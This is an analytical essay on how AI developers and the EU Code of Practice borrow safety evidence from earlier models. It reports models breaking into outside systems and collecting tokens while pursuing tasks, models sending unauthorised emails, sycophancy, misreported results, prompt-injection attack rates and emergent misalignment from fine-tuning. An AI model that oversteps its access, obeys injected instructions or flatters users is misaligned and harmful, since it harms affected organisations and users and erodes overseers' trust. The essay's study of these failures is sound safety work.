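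- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the test from various points, the model usually carried on, so the first outcome may have been luck.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that its surroundings were real, and adding more made little difference to its behaviour until the evidence became unmistakable. The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no goals beyond the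 assigned task and no attempts at concealment.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model behind the most worrying incident was therefore also the source of the "very low" rating that Anthropic had just carried over to Opus 5. Anthropic regularly runs these cybersecurity tests before releasing a model, so it probably already had evidence against that source model when it wrote the Opus 5 card.

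The continuity argument still holds in a narrow sense, because it concerns coherent dangerous goals and the incidents revealed none. But the earlier models had shown other warning signs. The February report mentions that Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager, sent emails without authorisation and aggressively collected login tokens. Anthropic considered such failures unlikely to contribute to any of the catastrophic outcomes it was assessing. The incidents involved more severe forms of the same tendencies. The earlier models were therefore a good guide to what kind of failure would occur, but Anthropic misjudged how serious it could become.

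They also show why a low overall failure rate can be poor evidence to borrow. The first three incidents involved 6 runs in about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was common in circumstances that had rarely arisen. None of the company's earlier tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and its audits before release did not reveal the problem.

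Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better in the simulation, taking harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Taken at face value, the result is a drift of 50 percentage points between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which have the same risk rating. The drift was in the safe direction, so inheriting the rating did not make Opus 5 look better than its source. But the rating did not reflect this large difference, and it would not have done so if Opus 5 had been the worse of the two.

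### What changed in August

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August. As Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. The ratings over the year were:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Risk from misalignment | Use of earlier models |
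|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Continuity with Opus 4.5 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Continuity with Opus 4.6, at less weight |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | Update of the Mythos Preview rating |
| July | Opus 5 | Very low | No worse than Fable 5 |
| August | All models as of 15 July | Low | Continuity again, with more uncertainty |
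| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | August argument carried over |

The August report covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2 but not Opus 5, so Anthropic did not directly revise the "very low" rating in the Opus 5 system card. But a few weeks after that card, in the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment of "our models" in general as low, which by implication includes Opus 5.

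Anthropic says in the same card that it raised the rating because it had become less certain, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower one. This resembles shifting weight to the vague component of a robust MAP prior, except that Anthropic used judgement to decide how far to move. It could not have calculated the change, because neither rating is numerical.

Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but thinks Anthropic's own reasoning already required it. The August report divides the risk into parts, one of which is the danger that someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave. Anthropic rates that part as low. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one part, so it could not have been "very low" even without the incidents.

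The system card for Mythos 5.1 borrows the August argument, which Anthropic believes "largely" still applies to the new model. The company notes that the evidence is weaker in one respect, because its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the August report. The assessment therefore relied more on the borrowed argument. Anthropic did not think the difference in use changed its confidence much, because several other arguments support the same conclusions.

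Several arguments provide more protection than one only if they can fail separately. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that many of its claims would fail together if its models turned out to be good at hiding what they do. The continuity argument is one of these claims, because it relies on earlier models having been unable to hide dangerous goals.

### Google's safety buffer

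Google DeepMind also borrows evidence from an earlier model when it lets a result below its alert threshold cover the models it builds before the next round of tests. The gap between that threshold and the dangerous level, called the safety buffer, is in statistical terms an assumed limit on drift. The next model must be ahead of the last one by less than the buffer, but it does not have to resemble it.

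Suppose the alert threshold on some test is 60 points and the dangerous level is 80, so the buffer is 20 points. The last model scored just under 60. If scores rise by an average of 10 points between rounds, with a standard deviation of 5, a new model has about a 2% chance of reaching 80 before the next round. That chance is sensitive to each assumption:

| Change in the assumptions | Chance of reaching the dangerous level |
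|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The tests understated the last model's ability by 5 points | 16% |
| The standard deviation of growth is 10 points | 16% |
| Both of the above | 31% |
| Average growth doubles to 20 points | 50% |

The buffer therefore has to cover testing errors as well as real progress. A company that develops models faster needs a wider buffer or more frequent tests. Most models will start further below the threshold than this one, which makes the assumption safer.

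Later results can prove a safety buffer wrong, which is a clear advantage over a continuity argument. After each round, the developer can compare the actual increase in scores with the buffer. If scores rose by 25 points, a 20-point buffer was too small, even if the model started too low to come near the dangerous level. A model that crosses the alert threshold uses up part of the buffer, so the developer can no longer assume that its successors are safe until the next round and has to examine them more closely.

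Results from Anthropic's models suggest how wide a buffer might have to be for cybersecurity. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete attacks in 410 attempts, and its successor Opus 5 produced 99. If the alert threshold had been 10% of attempts and the dangerous level 20%, Opus 4.8 would have been far below the alert threshold and Opus 5 above the dangerous level.

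The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks after Opus 5, and the number of complete attacks rose from 99 to 222. The company's general capability index rose only from 160.7 to 162.0, well within the margin of error. A developer who based the buffer on the general index would have seen almost no change while complete attacks more than doubled.

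## Evidence from other developers' models and the EU rule on similar safety

Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide for themselves when an earlier model's results can cover a new one. Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which a developer may skip some safety checks on a new model if it can show the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. The accepted model may belong to another company, though this is difficult in practice.

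As the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the voluntary Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have also signed, but Meta is not on the list of signatories. The rule on similar models is in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models and deals with "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale. Developers must always assess four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

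### The tests in Appendix 2

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rule in Appendix 2 of the chapter. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which is the accepted standard for the comparison. A model can be the reference for a particular systemic risk if it meets three tests:

1. **Status.** It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
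2. **Visibility.** The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. **No contrary evidence.** There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

1. **Scenarios.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
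2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

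Because the tests apply to one risk at a time, a new model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### What the status exempts a developer from

The largest exemption is from independent external evaluation. Before release, a developer must normally have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, but it can skip this for any risk where the model is similarly safe or safer. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report, or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, it can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months.

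The developer still has to monitor the model, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the tests. It is less clear whether the developer can reduce its own testing. The chapter lists no such exemption, but it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment and does not specify what a developer may reduce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets this as permitting less testing, and its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), allows "lighter-touch evaluations" of models that qualify.

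The developer itself judges whether its model qualifies. If it misjudges the comparison, it also loses the outside evaluation that might have revealed the mistake.

### When a reference model loses its status

If a reference model stops meeting the tests, the developer has six months to find another reference or do everything it had skipped. A model could therefore stay on sale without outside evaluation for six months after its developer stopped trusting the comparison, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

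Other duties in the chapter can apply sooner. A developer must update its report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and the chapter's glossary counts reference models as similar. If a developer had used Claude Mythos 5 as a reference in early July 2026, the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July would have been a reason to re-examine the dependent model straight away. If that model's risk was no longer acceptable, the developer would have had to add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

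### The rule as a borrowing design

The rule resembles the statistical method called test-then-pool. The developer looks for relevant differences between the new model and the reference model, and if it finds none, it borrows the verdict on the reference at full weight, without reducing that weight for partial similarity. The developer also has some test results for the new model, so it isn't relying on the reference alone.

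Like test-then-pool, the Code may miss differences when tests are small, depending on how developers interpret "within a negligible margin of error". On a loose reading, the new model passes a benchmark unless its score is significantly higher than the reference's at the 5% level. On a strict reading, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the new model is less than some fixed amount ahead, say 5 percentage points. If both models answer about half the questions correctly, the chances of passing are roughly:

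| Questions per model | Loose reading: model 5 points ahead passes | Strict reading: model 5 points ahead passes | Strict reading: equally capable model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 5% | 13% |
| 200 | 74% | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 5% | 72% |
| 3,400 | under 1% | 5% | 99% |

A developer benefits from using a short benchmark under the loose reading, because a more capable model is then less likely to score clearly higher, and from using a long one under the strict reading. The word "negligible" supports the strict reading, since the margin of error on a 50-question test is about 16 points, which is too large to be called negligible. Fewer questions would usually be needed if both models answered the same ones and their results were compared question by question.

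Some allowance for chance is necessary because the new model must pass every relevant benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks and no allowance, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts.

Developers must also allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". An allowance for measurement error lets the new model score slightly above the reference, while a safety margin should require it to score clearly below the reference or require a very precise comparison. The Code gives no number for either. On the virology test that Anthropic ran in July, Opus 5 scored 3 points higher than Mythos 5. A developer could claim to follow the Code whether it allowed 5 points for error, which would pass Opus 5 on that benchmark, or required a 5-point safety margin, which would fail it.

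### Comparison with Pocock's conditions

Pocock's six conditions for historical controls cover much of the same ground as Appendix 2:

| Pocock's condition | Closest requirement in Appendix 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same, precisely defined treatment | No known difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk | Differences the developer doesn't know about |
| Recent study with the same entry rules | None | No limit on the reference's age |
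| Same method of evaluation | Relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks | No explicit rule that both models get the same test settings |
| Similar patient characteristics | Scores no higher, and no known difference in capabilities or tendencies that would raise the risk | The models may differ in other ways |
| Same organisation and investigators | None, but visibility is easier to show for a developer's own models | Another company's model can qualify |
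| No other reason to expect different results | No other reasonable grounds to expect a higher risk | Little or none |

Pocock wanted the two groups to be alike, because a difference in either direction would distort the estimate of a treatment's effect. The Code only requires the new model to be no worse. This suits a safety claim, since a much weaker model can differ greatly from the reference and still be safer. But lightweight benchmarks mostly measure capability, so a new model that was weaker but more reckless would fail the tests only if the developer already knew it was reckless.

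The lack of a rule on test settings matters most if the developer works harder to bring out the reference model's full ability than the new model's, because the new model then looks weaker than it is. Using outdated, low scores for the reference is a safer mistake, because the new model must then score lower to count as similarly safe.

### Models from before the Code

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can become a reference without a full assessment. In a statement on the day of publication, the chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. The statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The developers of these three models could use them as references as long as there were no reasonable grounds to think the models' risks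 were unacceptable.

That condition is weaker than a finding that the risks are acceptable. It requires only that there be no known problems, so, like Anthropic's continuity argument, it depends on whether people would have noticed any. Developers may have tested these models thoroughly before release, but the Code does not require them to show that they did.

This shortcut becomes less useful each year. A new model must score no higher than its reference model, apart from negligible error and minor gains, so a reference model from early 2025 can be used to exempt only models that are about as capable or weaker, not new models at the frontier.

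### Whether an accepted model can become a reference

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then accepts model B because it is similarly safe. Appendix 2 does not directly say whether B can be the reference for model C.

The wording suggests that B can't be a reference for any risk on which it used an exemption. Unless it predates the Code, a reference must have gone through the full risk assessment. If B's own reference later loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted" parts of that same assessment, which implies that B's assessment was not complete. B could still be a reference for a different risk that the developer had assessed in full.

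One could also argue for the other answer. The rules require every model to go through the "full" assessment before release, and they require external evaluation "unless" the model is similarly safe, so B arguably completed everything they required of it. On that reading, a developer could go from A to B to C and so on, adding a little drift at each release.

The first answer is more convincing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which studies a different part of the Code, interprets the Code using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and its purpose. The chapter's preamble also calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A chain in which outsiders evaluated only the first model would work against that aim. The developer could avoid the problem by comparing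 C directly with A.

### Why the visibility test makes borrowing across companies hard

Appendix 2 assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself. This includes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give rivals the parameters of their leading models.

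Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come closer to qualifying as reference models. A developer can run the same tests with the same settings on its own model and an open-weight one, but it may not know how the other company trained its model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes the company as saying that it keeps its datasets and training methods private even for its open models. METR's template requires access to "weights and training details", which rules out these models as references for outsiders. The Code itself leaves some room to argue that less information is enough. Companies could also share the details under a confidential agreement.

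Published test results do not make up for the missing information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what eight developers disclosed about external testing of their models. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no external testing. The evaluators also had different kinds of access. OpenAI gave at least one of them a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind gave its evaluators, at most, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A model with its filters off may still refuse to answer, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

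The borrowing company would also have to track problems that appear later in the rival's model. Under the Code, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but not to competitors. A company could therefore keep relying on a rival's model without knowing that the model should have lost its reference status.

A developer needs much less information to borrow evidence for caution than to borrow a verdict of safety. METR's template notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level of biological capability. It then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has also reached that level, unless later evidence shows otherwise. If this presumption is wrong, a developer adds unnecessary safeguards, whereas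 wrongly borrowing a verdict of safety may leave a dangerous model without an outside check.

### Safe, or only a small addition to existing risk

A developer can also use a competitor's model to argue that its own adds little to existing risk, which is different from arguing that its model is safe. Suppose a model would create a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe through misuse if it were the only one available, but a rival already sells a similar model. Anyone who wants to misuse the new model can already use the rival's, so releasing the new one might raise the total chance only from 5% to 5.1%. The added risk is small, but the new model's own 5% risk is still far above a safety limit of 1%.

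Anthropic made a claim about safety when it rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026. Commitment 6 of the Code is a 2025 example of reasoning from small added risk. It requires developers to protect their models against theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. A developer that uses this exemption is claiming that its model is less capable than the downloadable one, which can be true even if both models are unsafe.

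Evidence for such a claim is easier to obtain because the developer needs to know what people can already do with the competitor's model, and it can often test this without knowing how the competitor trained it. But the claim also becomes easier to make as the competitor's model becomes more dangerous. If twenty releases each add 0.1 percentage points, the total chance in the example rises from 5% to 7%, even though every developer was right that its own addition was small. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let the industry weaken its standards over time.

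The argument also depends on the competitor's model staying available. A company can withdraw or add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall parameters that people have downloaded. It therefore makes sense for the Code to use downloadable models as the baseline and to limit the exemption to security measures.

The argument that a model adds little risk because a similar one is already available is a poor one when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A second model may add little to the risk of a planned attack, since the attacker could use either one. But if a model breaks into a company's systems while doing a routine task, the existence of an equally unsafe rival model does not reduce the harm.

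### Use and criticism of the exemption

There appears to be no public record of a developer using the "similarly safe or safer" exemption. Developers could be using it without such a record, because they send their justification to the AI Office and the status removes the duty to publish a summary. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5 follows similar reasoning, but the company may not have claimed the exemption. The AI Office is now better able to find out who has used it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that it sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

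While the Code was still in draft, the think tank interface wanted external evaluation to be the default, with an exemption only for developers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text includes much the same exemption and adds another for similarly safe models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the March 2025 draft was much weaker than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves from external assessment.

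The main defence of the exemption is that it directs effort to the models that need it most. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of a developer training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Claude, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, nevertheless calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

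Borrowing is well justified in that example because one developer trained all three models, knows how they differ and has a recent assessment of the most capable one. The proposal from interface would have required outside evaluation of all three, when the field of external evaluation was, by interface's own account, still young. But Appendix 2 also allows comparisons with much older models and with other companies' models. An age limit for the reference model and a numerical safety margin would have excluded many of the weaker comparisons while keeping the exemption for models like Sonnet and Haiku. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and both could be added then.

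## Changes between models that break exchangeability

An age limit on reference models would help because capability usually rises with each new AI model, rather than varying at random around a stable level. Older reference models therefore tend to be further behind. Behaviour also changes between releases, in directions that are harder to predict.

### Why the order of releases matters

If three successive models were exchangeable, a hacking task that only two of them can do would be as likely to defeat only the newest model as only the oldest. Few people who know how AI develops would agree, because failure by only the oldest model is ordinary progress, while failure by only the newest means it has lost an ability that both its predecessors had.

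A developer who averages over earlier models and ignores this trend will underestimate the next one. Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task rises by b percentage points with each release, and the developer predicts the next model's rate from the average of the last k models. That average describes a model (k + 1)/2 releases back, so the prediction is too low by

bias = b(k + 1)/2

If b is 4 points, the error is 4 points with one earlier model, 12 with five and 20 with nine. Under the MAP prior, extra sources always made the borrowed evidence worth more, but when the analysis leaves out a trend, each additional old model makes the prediction worse.

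The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Borrowing evidence from a less capable model makes the claim that a new model lacks an ability look stronger than it is. Best and colleagues argue that errors from drift in opposite directions balance on average. This holds if the prior correctly describes how drift varies, but a prior centred on the old models' average is wrong when successors are usually more capable.

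Suppose a developer predicts a new model's score on a dangerous-capability test from its predecessors' scores, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. To keep false claims at 5%, the developer calls the model safe only if its predicted score is at least 8.2 points below the limit. If successors are as likely to be weaker as stronger, a model exactly at the limit is called safe 5% of the time. This rises to 26% if successors are 5 points more capable on average, and to 64% if they are 10 points more capable.

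The trend follows capability more closely than release date, because developers also release small, cheap models that are weaker than older large ones. Ranking models by capability does not fully solve the problem, since the ranking depends on the task. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, as weaker overall than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. But when it tested versions of both models with reduced safety training on running a simulated online campaign to discourage voting, Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the success criteria and Mythos Preview met 59.5%. Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 would still need substantial human direction, but an upper limit on this ability borrowed from Mythos Preview would have been too low.

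### A network that no earlier model had solved

Capability can also jump from one release to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never broke into the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, without human help.

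Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

Several conditions limit what the result means for real companies. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated security controls were running, but no security staff were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. But the models had no internet access and, unlike in earlier networks, AISI had not planted a weak route for them to find.

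None of this explains the difference between Sol and its successors if all three worked under the same conditions. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text or different prompts. Sol's failure under one set of limits therefore doesn't prove that it lacked the ability.

The effect of borrowing Sol's record depends on how many attempts Sol made. Suppose it made 12 and failed them all. A developer who started with a flat prior and treated GPT-6 Astra as exchangeable with Sol would have expected Astra to succeed about 7% of the time, and would have been 99.99% sure that its success rate was below one half. The same developer would have given eleven successes in a row a probability of about one in 2.5 million.

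Even after the new tests, Sol's runs would distort the estimates:

| Evidence used | Estimated success rate, GPT-6 Astra | Estimated success rate, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own runs | 92% | 93% |
| Own runs and Sol's at half weight | 63% | 65% |
| Own runs and Sol's at full weight | 48% | 50% |

The robust mixture prior would have handled this well. If it had started with half its weight on Sol's record, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have reduced that weight to about five in a million. Drift this large is dangerous mainly when a developer relies on the old result instead of repeating the test.

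GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are not exchangeable either if the danger depends on how quickly or cheaply someone can mount an attack. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Borrowing from GPT-6 Astra to assess GPT-6.2 Astra looks much safer when only success rates are compared, because the results agree perfectly and the estimated rate rises only from 93% to 96%. But both models had reached the top of the scale, where a success rate can't show any further improvement.

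The jump was much less visible in tests of separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra and describes the differences as smaller on individual tasks than on complete scenarios. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

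Modest gains of this kind can turn a model that usually fails a long task into one that usually succeeds. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 85%, it completes all of them about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step. Still, a safety claim about a long task may no longer hold after a seemingly minor improvement on each step.

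### Behaviour that does not follow the trend

If safety behaviour improved steadily with capability, borrowing from older models would at least be cautious, because it would make the new model look worse than it was. Some behaviour does improve this way. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures of alignment. It took fewer reckless and destructive actions, and in a dedicated test it was overconfident about a tenth as often. It was also the first Claude model that never misreported flawed results in a test of that behaviour.

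Yet Opus 4.8 was easier to attack through prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. The table arranges four Claude models in rough order of capability. The first three rows give the share of single attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting and had no additional safeguards:

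| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection while coding | 12.7% | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Injection while operating a computer | 12.0% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Injection while browsing | 50.7% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| Refusal of malicious coding requests | 89.3% | 91.2% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Refusal of malicious computer tasks | 84.8% | 89.3% | 81.7% | 93.8% |

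A developer who carried over Opus 4.7's attack success rate for computer use would have underestimated Opus 4.8's by a factor of 15. The test covered only 14 cases, but the gap also appears when an attacker gets 200 attempts at each case, succeeding in seven cases against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7. In coding, a persistent attacker did about equally well against both models, with success rates of 57.5% against Opus 4.8 and 60% against Opus 4.7.

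Closely related behaviours can also change in opposite directions between models. Opus 4.8 refused more malicious requests than Opus 4.7 when writing code, but fewer when operating a computer. It carried out or began 41 of 224 malicious computer tasks, compared with 24 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the increase to a greater willingness to start a task without examining its purpose. A general claim that Opus 4.8 refuses malicious requests more often would therefore be false for computer use.

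Anthropic's summary of these results is more reassuring than its tables. Anthropic writes that its additional safeguards close the gap in prompt injection between the two models in practice. With those safeguards on, single attempts against Opus 4.8 still succeeded 2.1% of the time in coding, compared with 0.4% for Opus 4.7, and 5.1% of the time in computer use, compared with 0.6%. Opus 4.8 did better only in browsing, at 0.5% compared with 4.2%. Testers had developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, so those attacks may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

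Across the four models, the values in the first two injection rows fall, rise and fall again as capability increases. Someone who had seen only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 might have concluded that more capable models resist injection better, and would have been wrong about the next release but right about Mythos Preview. Four models are too few to distinguish a trend with one exception from no trend.

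Total risk can also rise even when a new model behaves better, because the model is more capable. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports refusal rates for the same two models whose results on AISI's network differed so sharply. On tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But a model causes harm only if it both agrees to help and is able to. If requests that got through to Sol never led to a successful attack and those that got through to Astra did so 92% of the time, the overall rate of successful attacks would rise from zero to about 8%. This calculation is crude because it multiplies results from different tests, but it shows why a developer can't borrow an old record of harmless outcomes just because the new model refuses more often.

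### Small changes in training, large changes in behaviour

Anthropic's continuity argument requires the old and new models to have had similar training. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers give a finished model a little extra training, show how hard it is to judge whether a difference in training is small. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws not disclosed to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example giving malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

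The wider misbehaviour depended more on the context of the examples than on the code in them. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model learned to write much the same flawed code without misbehaving more widely. Two fine-tuned models could therefore behave very differently despite having trained on nearly identical code. A developer reading a list of training changes would not have foreseen this without already knowing what to look for.

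These experiments used training data that no responsible developer would choose, so they do not show how often ordinary updates go wrong. An ordinary update did go wrong in late April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

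In the GPT-4o case, the source was an earlier version of the new model, with the same name and most of the same training. The evidence that users had been safe with it was extensive, recent and from the same company. That evidence was excellent by most of Pocock's criteria, but it was misleading about the one behaviour that had changed.

### Predicting a better model from weaker ones

Even with an accurate list of what has changed, a developer has to predict how the new model will perform. Researchers who study benchmark prediction have tested how well earlier models' results help with this. The developer runs the new model on a small part of a benchmark, usually to save money, and uses earlier models' answers to estimate its score on the whole benchmark.

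*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions. On 19 benchmarks, the study used one group of models as sources and predicted the scores of others, which were either similar to the sources or more accurate. Borrowing worked for similar models. Most of the elaborate methods did worse than a very simple one, which chooses questions at random and then uses the source models' results to learn how answers on those questions relate to answers on the rest.

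The advantage largely disappeared when the new model was better than the source models. In that case, none of the existing methods consistently beat the new model's average score on a random sample of questions, which uses no evidence from other models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt concluded that benchmark prediction fails at the frontier, where developers need it most.

The hardest questions show why. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and no source model has solved 300 of them. The source data then hold no information about which of those 300 a better model would solve first, and a method that learned from these data would predict failure on all of them. If the new model solves 200 of them and 650 of the other questions, its true score is 85%, but the method predicts 65% even if its predictions for the other 700 are all correct. The new model's average score on 100 random questions is an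 unbiased estimate with a standard error of only about 3.4 points.

Many tests of dangerous capabilities consist almost entirely of such questions, because developers design them to be too hard for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on AISI's network is an extreme case. A list of failures does not show whether the model was one small improvement away from success or nowhere near it.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also proposed a method that did consistently beat the random sample, even for better models. It starts with the borrowed predictions for the whole benchmark, measures their average error on a random sample of questions that the new model has answered, and corrects the overall estimate by that amount. In the example, the sample would show that the predictions were about 20 points too low.

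This protects against a bad source much as the method by Zhou and colleagues does in randomised trials. The borrowed predictions can reduce random error, while the new model's answers to randomly chosen questions remove the bias. The benefit depends on how similar the models are. If the predictions were wrong on 50 of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the plain average. If they were wrong on 200, it would be about 3.8, which is worse than the plain average. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the gains were generally modest.

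Later methods use earlier models' answers more efficiently. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) places models in a common space even if they have answered different questions, and proves that this needs no more new answers than methods restricted to questions the models share. The proof does not limit the error for a new model that is better than all the models it borrows from. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tries to estimate how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. However, predictors that have all learned from the same weaker models may agree because they share the same mistake.

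### How predictable the trend is

A developer can respond that old results are still useful if the analysis models the trend. If capability rises steadily, the models may still be exchangeable in how far they fall above or below the trend line. Medical trials use the same idea when they adjust for known differences between patients.

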